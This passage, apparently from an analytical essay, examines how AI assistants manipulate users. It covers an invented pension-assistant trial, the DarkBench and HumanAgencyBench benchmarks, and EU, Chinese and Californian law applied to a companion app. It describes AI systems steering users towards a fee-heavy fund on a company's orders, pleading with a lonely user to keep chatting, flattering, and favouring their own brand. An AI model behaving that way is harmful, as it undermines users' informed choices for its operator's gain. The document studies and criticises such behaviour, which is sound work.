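Both groups used an assistant, so comparing them cannot reveal any harm common to both versions. Even a neutral assistant might leave people out of practice at comparing accounts. The team therefore needs another group that had no assistant. If 78 per cent of that group moved to a better account, the neutral version would also seem to have harmed its users, though less than the steering version did. Whether that harm is acceptable depends on what they gained, such as hours saved or fewer expensive mistakes.

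A follow-up should also look at the employee's pension, because a short-lived influence on a preference can have a permanent effect if the person acts on it once and never revisits the decision. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, most of the change in opinion faded in the months after the conversation. The employee's enthusiasm for Fund A might fade just as quickly, but she could still remain in the fund for thirty years.

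On these invented results, the steering is undue because it made employees less responsive to a fee they cared about, had its largest effect on grieving people, and left its users worse at choosing for themselves. The company's extra earnings do not justify this. Edna's university also used a default that changed what people did, but it helped her act on a view she already held, and she could opt out. The assessment would change if the university had moved its staff into an expensive fund and they had stayed there whatever it charged.

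### What people can report about themselves

People cannot report an influence they did not notice, so asking the employees whether the assistant had manipulated them could have missed manipulation, though it would have taken much less work. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, most participants who talked to a manipulative agent called it helpful. People may also report manipulation where there was none. For example, someone who has just read a warning about manipulation may see it in a fair comparison of fees.

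The wording of a question also influences the answer. Sugden had doubted that people commonly admit to problems of self-control, so Sunstein asked about 200 people online. He found that 55 per cent somewhat agreed that they had such a problem and 15 per cent strongly agreed, though he presents this only as a preliminary test. He began his question by telling them that many people believe they have a self-control problem, and gave overeating, smoking, drinking and saving too little as examples. That introduction resembles the messages about what other people do that he counts as nudges. Some respondents may have agreed partly because it made agreeing seem normal.

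Mary's case suggests a way to make self-reports more informative. The team could steer another group towards Fund B and ask both steered groups whether they are glad of their choice. If 85 per cent are glad in each, the team cannot tell from their answers which fund suits people. If the employees in Fund A are much less satisfied after a year of paying its fees, their answers are more informative, because they are now based on experience that the assistant did not select.

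Self-reports also don't settle which standard of rationality to apply. Pettigrew discusses someone who pays £140 a month into a pension and whom the government would like to nudge towards £200. Whether she would endorse the nudge on reflection depends on how much she cares about her retired self, and theorists disagree about how little she can rationally care. Pettigrew would nearly always go by the saver's own view of rationality, unless she holds it because of misleading evidence. So the assessor should ask her what she thinks about the trade-off, and not count her as biased merely because she prefers to spend the £60 now.

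### Benchmarks for AI models

Few developers could run such a trial for every new version of a model. Benchmarks are a faster alternative, in which researchers send a model a fixed set of prompts and score its replies.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen et al., 2025) tests for "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that steer users against their intentions, often for profit. Its 660 prompts, in six categories, check whether a model favours its developer's products, fosters a false friendship, flatters, poses as a person, produces harmful content, or changes the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it. Fourteen models, all now old, answered each prompt once. Three language models judged the replies and found a dark pattern in 48 per cent on average. The rate was 79 per cent for changing the meaning of a text and 13 per cent for flattery. Kran and colleagues designed the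 prompts to provoke this behaviour, so the figures do not show how often it occurs in ordinary use.

The average also depends on which categories the benchmark includes. GPT-4 scored 49 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 48, where a higher score is worse. The harmful content category covers material such as advice for criminals, which may be dangerous without steering the user who asked for it. Without that category, GPT-4 falls to 45 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro rises to 50, which reverses their ranking. The separate category scores are therefore more useful than the average to a buyer who wants an assistant that will not manipulate its users.

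*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests for good behaviour as well as bad. It uses 3,000 user queries written by language models to test 25 assistants on six behaviours, including asking clarifying questions, correcting misinformation and leaving important decisions to the user. Each reply starts with 10 points, and a language model deducts points for listed faults. In one test, a statistics student asks for help understanding a result but does not want to be told the answer. An assistant that asked guiding questions and suggested an experiment kept all 10 points. Another explained the answer outright, drew 18 points in deductions and received the minimum score of zero.

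Anthropic's models gave the most support overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation. In these tests, the user has a very unusual value, such as a fondness for palindromes, and must choose between it and an ordinary benefit such as money. An assistant scores well if it accepts the value and badly if it steers the user towards the ordinary benefit. This is a reasonable way to detect an assistant that replaces a person's aims with conventional ones. But a friend might also ask the user whether she really wants to turn down a better salary for a palindrome, and the question could help her form a well-reasoned preference. The score distinguishes pressure from a reason to reconsider less cleanly than a trial could. Sturgeon and colleagues describe the benchmark as a diagnostic tool and discourage using it as a leaderboard or a score to maximise.

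Automated judges also have faults. Kran and colleagues found signs that the judge from Google's Gemini family was more lenient than the other judges about Gemini models' bias towards their own brand. Using several judges helps to expose such leniency. Sturgeon and colleagues compared scores given by four leading models with scores given by 468 people, which is a good way to check whether automated judges read replies as people do. No judge, human or automated, can tell from a reply alone what the user would have chosen otherwise. Nor can a judge tell from the sentence "Fund A is popular with people your age" whether the claim is true or whether the company earns a commission.

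Both benchmarks also score single replies. Xu and colleagues argue that in emotionally close conversations the harm usually comes from a long series of exchanges, such as many small affirmations that together make a delusion more coherent. Each reply can be warm and suitable when the judge reads it alone. A benchmark could simulate longer conversations, but the simulated user would have to change as a real user does, and researchers do not yet know enough about those changes to check whether the simulation is accurate.

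Finally, companies often control a model with instructions that users never see, and Kran and colleagues could not systematically test their effects. The pension company's order to favour Fund A would probably be in such instructions. The underlying model might score well on every benchmark and still steer employees once the company had installed it, so someone has to test the product that the employees use.

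## Where the law draws the line

A company can steer its users badly enough to fail the assessment applied to the pension assistant without breaking any law. The European Union, China and several American states now have rules on manipulative AI systems or AI companions, but they differ in what they forbid.

Suppose Lena, who is forty and recently divorced, pays a monthly subscription for a companion app and talks to it most evenings. When she says goodnight, it replies that it hates being alone and begs her to stay. She usually stays another half hour. She knows it is software. Nobody at the company wrote the plea, but the system learned from users' responses that pleading keeps them talking.

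### The techniques that the EU's AI Act bans

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans a short list of practices outright. Point (a) concerns manipulation and deception, and point (b) concerns the exploitation of vulnerable people. Both have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that point (a) applies to anyone who sells, supplies or uses an AI system, if all of the following are true:

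- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, people take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- That decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Earlier drafts named only "subliminal techniques", and commentators disagreed about what the phrase covered. Psychologists normally use "subliminal" for stimuli that people perceive without noticing. Briefings on the original proposal gave the hypothetical example of an inaudible sound that keeps a lorry driver driving longer than is safe. Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues (2023), in *What Is a Subliminal Technique?*, argued that a ban on such stimuli alone would miss most of the influence that worries people. The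 effects of subliminal stimuli are weak, tend to vanish within a tenth of a second, and seem to trigger only actions that a person already intends. The same stimulus may be subliminal for one driver and noticeable to another.

Bermúdez and colleagues proposed a broader definition, under which a technique is subliminal if people are likely to remain unaware of the attempt to influence them, of how it works, or of its effect on their decisions, values or beliefs. Their examples include a make-up advertisement with one slogan for extroverts and another for introverts. Few of the people who see it know that a system matched the slogan to their personality, even though they all know it is an advertisement.

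Bermúdez and colleagues respond to the worry that this definition covers nearly everything online. They argue that many AI systems, such as those that compress images, do not affect anyone's decisions, and that a technique counts only if it predictably leaves people unaware, not just now and then. They add that the Act forbids subliminal techniques only when they distort behaviour in harmful ways. This harm condition is the most important limit, because without it the broad definition would bring a great deal of ordinary personalised advertising under the ban.

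The guidelines define "subliminal" almost as broadly, although most of their examples are hidden images, sounds or vibrations. The definition matters less now because the final text also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques. The guidelines are not binding, and the announcement that accompanied them, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

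The European Commission does not require that anyone intend the manipulation for a system to count as "purposefully manipulative". A system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people rate its answers more highly when it uses them. The guidelines exclude incidental manipulation, provided that the company has taken suitable precautions. Lena's app would be hard to excuse on this ground, because its training rewarded the pleading. Lena sees the plea for what it is, but that does little to help the company, because the Act's preamble covers techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist.

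### Impaired judgement, a changed decision and significant harm

Under the guidelines, an "appreciable" impairment is a substantial one. To make an informed decision, a person needs to understand her options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may affect her behaviour. These requirements overlap with those for preference-forming capacity, but they leave out time to think and room to revise. Authorities normally consider an average member of the system's target group. If the manipulation is personalised, they may consider a specific person instead. This partly solves the problem that a hypernudge can target whoever is least able to resist it.

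Lena knows she has to get up at six and that she can close the app, so the company could argue that she makes a small, informed choice to keep chatting. But the experiments on companion apps suggest that enjoyment is not the main reason people stay after such a plea. An authority would need enough evidence that the pleading is likely to distort users' decisions, but it would not have to prove that Lena herself would otherwise have gone to bed.

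A case against the app would probably fail for lack of significant harm. Under the guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and its significance depends on factors such as severity, scale, duration and cumulative effect. Bruises would normally be too minor. The guidelines say the ban may apply to a companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour that could end in suicide. It does not apply to another that imitates a person to be more engaging but is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. Lena's app works on her feelings as the first one does, but so far she has only lost some sleep. If there were good evidence that such pleading leads to depression, an authority could act before she became ill.

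The threshold also permits some influence that bypasses reasoning. In another example from the guidelines, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It falls outside the ban because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit lasts. The guidelines add that the chatbot makes no hidden attempt to influence decisions beyond promoting healthy habits. This is an odd defence, because subliminal techniques work by being hidden. Like the man whose canteen preselected lentils, the smoker may end up healthier without reasoning any better.

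### A closed list of vulnerabilities

Point (b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies whatever technique the system uses and without proof that it appreciably impaired a person's ability to decide, on the presumption that these people are already less able to protect themselves. The ban still requires significant harm, though harm that most adults can tolerate may be significant for a child.

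The third category includes extreme poverty and can include temporary unemployment or heavy debt. The guidelines exclude loneliness because anybody may experience it. Point (b) therefore does not protect Lena, and the same reasoning would probably exclude the recently bereaved employees in the imagined pension trial. Point (a) could still protect them.

Xu and colleagues argue that no list of vulnerable groups can be complete. They also discuss "pathogenic" vulnerability, which arises when something meant to help a person makes them more exposed to harm. For example, a companion app designed to relieve loneliness may take up evenings that a user would have spent with friends. She was not in any listed group when she installed the app, but using it has made her easier to exploit.

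Companies that breach either point face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities have been able to enforce the bans since 2 August 2025. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026) reported that no authority had announced any action under them. At that point, the Commission's reading of Article 5 was untested.

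### Undue influence in consumer law

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids misleading practices and aggressive ones, which use harassment, coercion or "undue influence". It defines undue influence as exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure, even without using or threatening force, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision.

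This legal meaning is narrower than the working definition of undue influence, because it requires both power and pressure. The travel assistant's ticked box does not put the consultant under pressure. The label "best for you" could still be unlawful as a misleading practice.

The definition fits Lena's app better. Her attachment to it gives the company power over her that an ordinary shop lacks, and the app's pleading uses that power to pressure her. The directive covers decisions about transactions, so her case is strongest if the app pleads when she tries to cancel her subscription and weaker if it pleads when she only wants to go to bed. The European Commission points out that consumer law has no threshold of significant harm, so she would not have to become ill or fall into debt first.

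In a 2024 case about the Italian lender Compass Banca, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair the decisions of even the average consumer, whom EU law describes as reasonably well informed and observant. This weakens the argument a company might make that such a consumer would ignore a begging chatbot.

The Digital Services Act also bars online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, from designing their interfaces to deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Hiding a cancel button behind five screens would be a typical violation. The rule does not apply where the 2005 directive already does, and a separate companion app may not count as a platform, so the rule is unlikely to help Lena.

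### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed to replace the 2005 directive with a Digital Fairness Act, which would keep the existing definitions of misleading and aggressive practices and add a list of forbidden dark patterns. As of early December, the proposal still had to go through the EU's legislative procedure (Kennedy van der Laan, *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

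One item on the list is shaming consumers for choices that do not benefit the business. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Publishes Long-awaited Digital Fairness Act* (2026) gives the message "We're sad to see you go" as an example. If a message this mild counts as shaming, a company would struggle to defend an app that begs a customer not to cancel. It is less clear whether the ban would cover an app that pleads with a user at bedtime, when no purchase or subscription is at stake.

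According to Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026), the proposal would also let adults switch off features that simulate interpersonal relations, while minors should not have such features at all. An off switch would suit a shopping assistant that pretends to be a friend better than a companion app, because the simulated relationship is what Lena pays for. She would need a way to turn off only the app's pleading.

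Some members of the European Parliament object to relying on off switches. In The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, Kathleen Van Brempt complains that this leaves all the responsibility with users, when the design is meant to undermine their choice. Her group wants addictive features to stay off until a user explicitly consents to them. The objection applies strongly to Lena, who would be most likely to look for the switch just when the app was using pleas to keep her there.

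The proposal would change more for the travel consultant. It would ban pre-ticked boxes. According to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026), a business whose AI agent makes contracts for consumers would also have to ask them at first use how much they want to delegate. The consultant could choose to confirm every booking, accept whatever the assistant selects, or confirm only some bookings, such as those above a maximum price, and she could change her answer at any time. These rules would give her more control over what the assistant buys but do less to protect how she forms her preferences, since an assistant could stay within her price limit and still describe the fares in whatever way earns its maker the most commission. She would then have to show that the descriptions were misleading.

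### Rules written for AI companions

A separate EU proposal is more specific about AI companions, but only for minors. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would require providers to avoid simulating interpersonal relations in ways likely to create emotional dependency. Zarkos (2026), in *Article 14 of the Proposed EU KIDS Act*, says the proposal is new because it focuses on how a system builds a relationship rather than on whether its content is harmful. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, asks where engagement ends and dependency begins, and how a provider can test for harm that may emerge only over time.

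China already restricts companion chatbots for adults as well as minors. Its rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, forbid such chatbots to encourage emotional reliance, according to Social Media Today's *China bans romantic relationships with AI companions*. They also ban virtual relationships with minors and require companies to alert a user's emergency contact if they detect an emotional crisis. On this description, Lena's app probably breaks the rule on emotional reliance, whether or not she suffers any harm. But a broad reading of that rule could also forbid an app to invite a widower back for the nightly chat that helps him cope. And users who know that the company is watching for signs of a crisis, and must alert someone if it finds them, may stop confiding in the app.

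California's SB 243 mainly requires disclosure and safeguards. Operators of companion chatbots must make clear that users are talking to software if they might otherwise be misled, have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and remind known minors to take breaks. The law does not specifically forbid an app from pleading with an adult. Mills (2026) stresses in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that the law lets individuals sue without waiting for a regulator.

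Mills also reports settlements in five wrongful-death cases and a €5 million Italian fine against the companion app Replika, and concludes that companies now face concrete legal liability. That conclusion is too strong for Lena's case, because a settlement does not decide what the law requires, and the Italian fine was for breaches of data protection law, including poor age checks.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Likely verdict on Lena's app |
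|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | In force | Lawful unless significant harm is likely |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | In force | Lawful, because loneliness is not a listed vulnerability |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force | Possibly undue influence, especially if she is trying to cancel |
| Digital Services Act | In force | Probably does not apply |
| Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | Unlawful if the plea counts as shaming; she could also switch off the simulated relationship |
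| KIDS Act | Proposed | Protects minors only |
| China's rules | In force | Unlawful, because the app encourages emotional reliance |
| California's SB 243 | In force | Lawful if the company meets its duties on disclosure and safety |

If Lena were fifteen, several conclusions would change. Her age would count as a vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b), though the harm would still have to be significant. The KIDS Act would protect her once it is in force, and the Chinese rules would ban the relationship itself. In California, an operator that knew her age would have to remind her to take breaks, but the app could still plead with her between reminders.

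### What a harm threshold misses

None of these rules directly addresses whether Lena is becoming less able to decide how to spend her evenings. Her capacity to form preferences is intact if she laughs at the plea and stays because she is enjoying herself, but not if she feels so guilty that she has stopped considering other plans, even though she may sleep well.

The AI Act includes an impaired ability to decide among the conditions in point (a), and the guidelines extend this to forming opinions and beliefs. But the Act treats this damage to judgement as a step towards some further harm. The travel consultant loses the habit of comparing fares whether flexible tickets cost £5 or £500 more, but there is less financial harm to prove when the difference is £5. The harm threshold also makes it easy to overlook people whose preferences have changed so thoroughly that they are content and so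 have no reason to complain.

An assistant that shifts a small share of votes may decide an election without harming anyone's health or finances. The guidelines mention broader harm to society, but mostly as something that accompanies harm to individuals.

A court could narrow this gap by counting lasting damage to judgement as a harm in its own right. The guidelines provide some basis for this, as they include impaired cognitive development and reduced cognitive capacity among the harms that addictive systems may do to children. But for adults, they define psychological harm in terms of mental health and psychological and emotional well-being, which does not obviously cover a contented person who has stopped thinking for herself.

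Another approach is to regulate a design before it causes injury. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue in *Digital Fairness Act* that manipulative and addictive designs can systematically undermine users' autonomy, and that they follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement. On this argument, regulators have reason to examine any companion app that earns more the longer its users stay. The Commission has also promoted its proposal on financial grounds, estimating that it could save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year (Cyprus Mail, *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps*, 2026). Financial savings are easier to estimate than the number of people who have lost some ability to judge for themselves.

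### The case for a high threshold

The European Commission says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, because violations interfere most with other people's freedom and lead to the highest fines. A company needs to know beforehand which practices could cost it 7 per cent of its turnover. The developer of a fitness chatbot can foresee that someone may collapse if it tells users to exercise without rest or water. Predicting whether users' judgement will be worse in a year is much harder, and testing it might take a trial that lasts for months and has a control group that doesn't use the product. An authority would find it just as hard to prove its case. Bermúdez and colleagues warn that if a ban is too broad, companies may have to check every system that could affect a decision, and may give up useful products to avoid the risk.

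A low threshold could also prevent helpful influence. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which companion systems supported isolated people and reduced suicidal thoughts among students who had nobody else to talk to. If the law banned any system that people come to rely on, these users would lose that support, and some might move to unregulated software.

These are good reasons not to impose an outright ban and a huge fine whenever a system impairs someone's judgement. They count for less against milder measures, such as requiring makers of widely used assistants to test the effects of long-term use, or letting a regulator order a company to remove a feature. A regulator could reasonably act on weaker evidence to stop an app from pleading with users than to take the app off the market.

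A high threshold in the AI Act is also easier to accept if other laws cover the less serious cases. Consumer law gives Lena some protection because she is a paying customer. It probably wouldn't help the courier whose scheduling app pressures her into Sunday shifts, or the residents whose council steers them through its own assistant, because they are not customers. Employment law or rules on public bodies might protect them, but if not, they would have to show significant harm under the AI Act.
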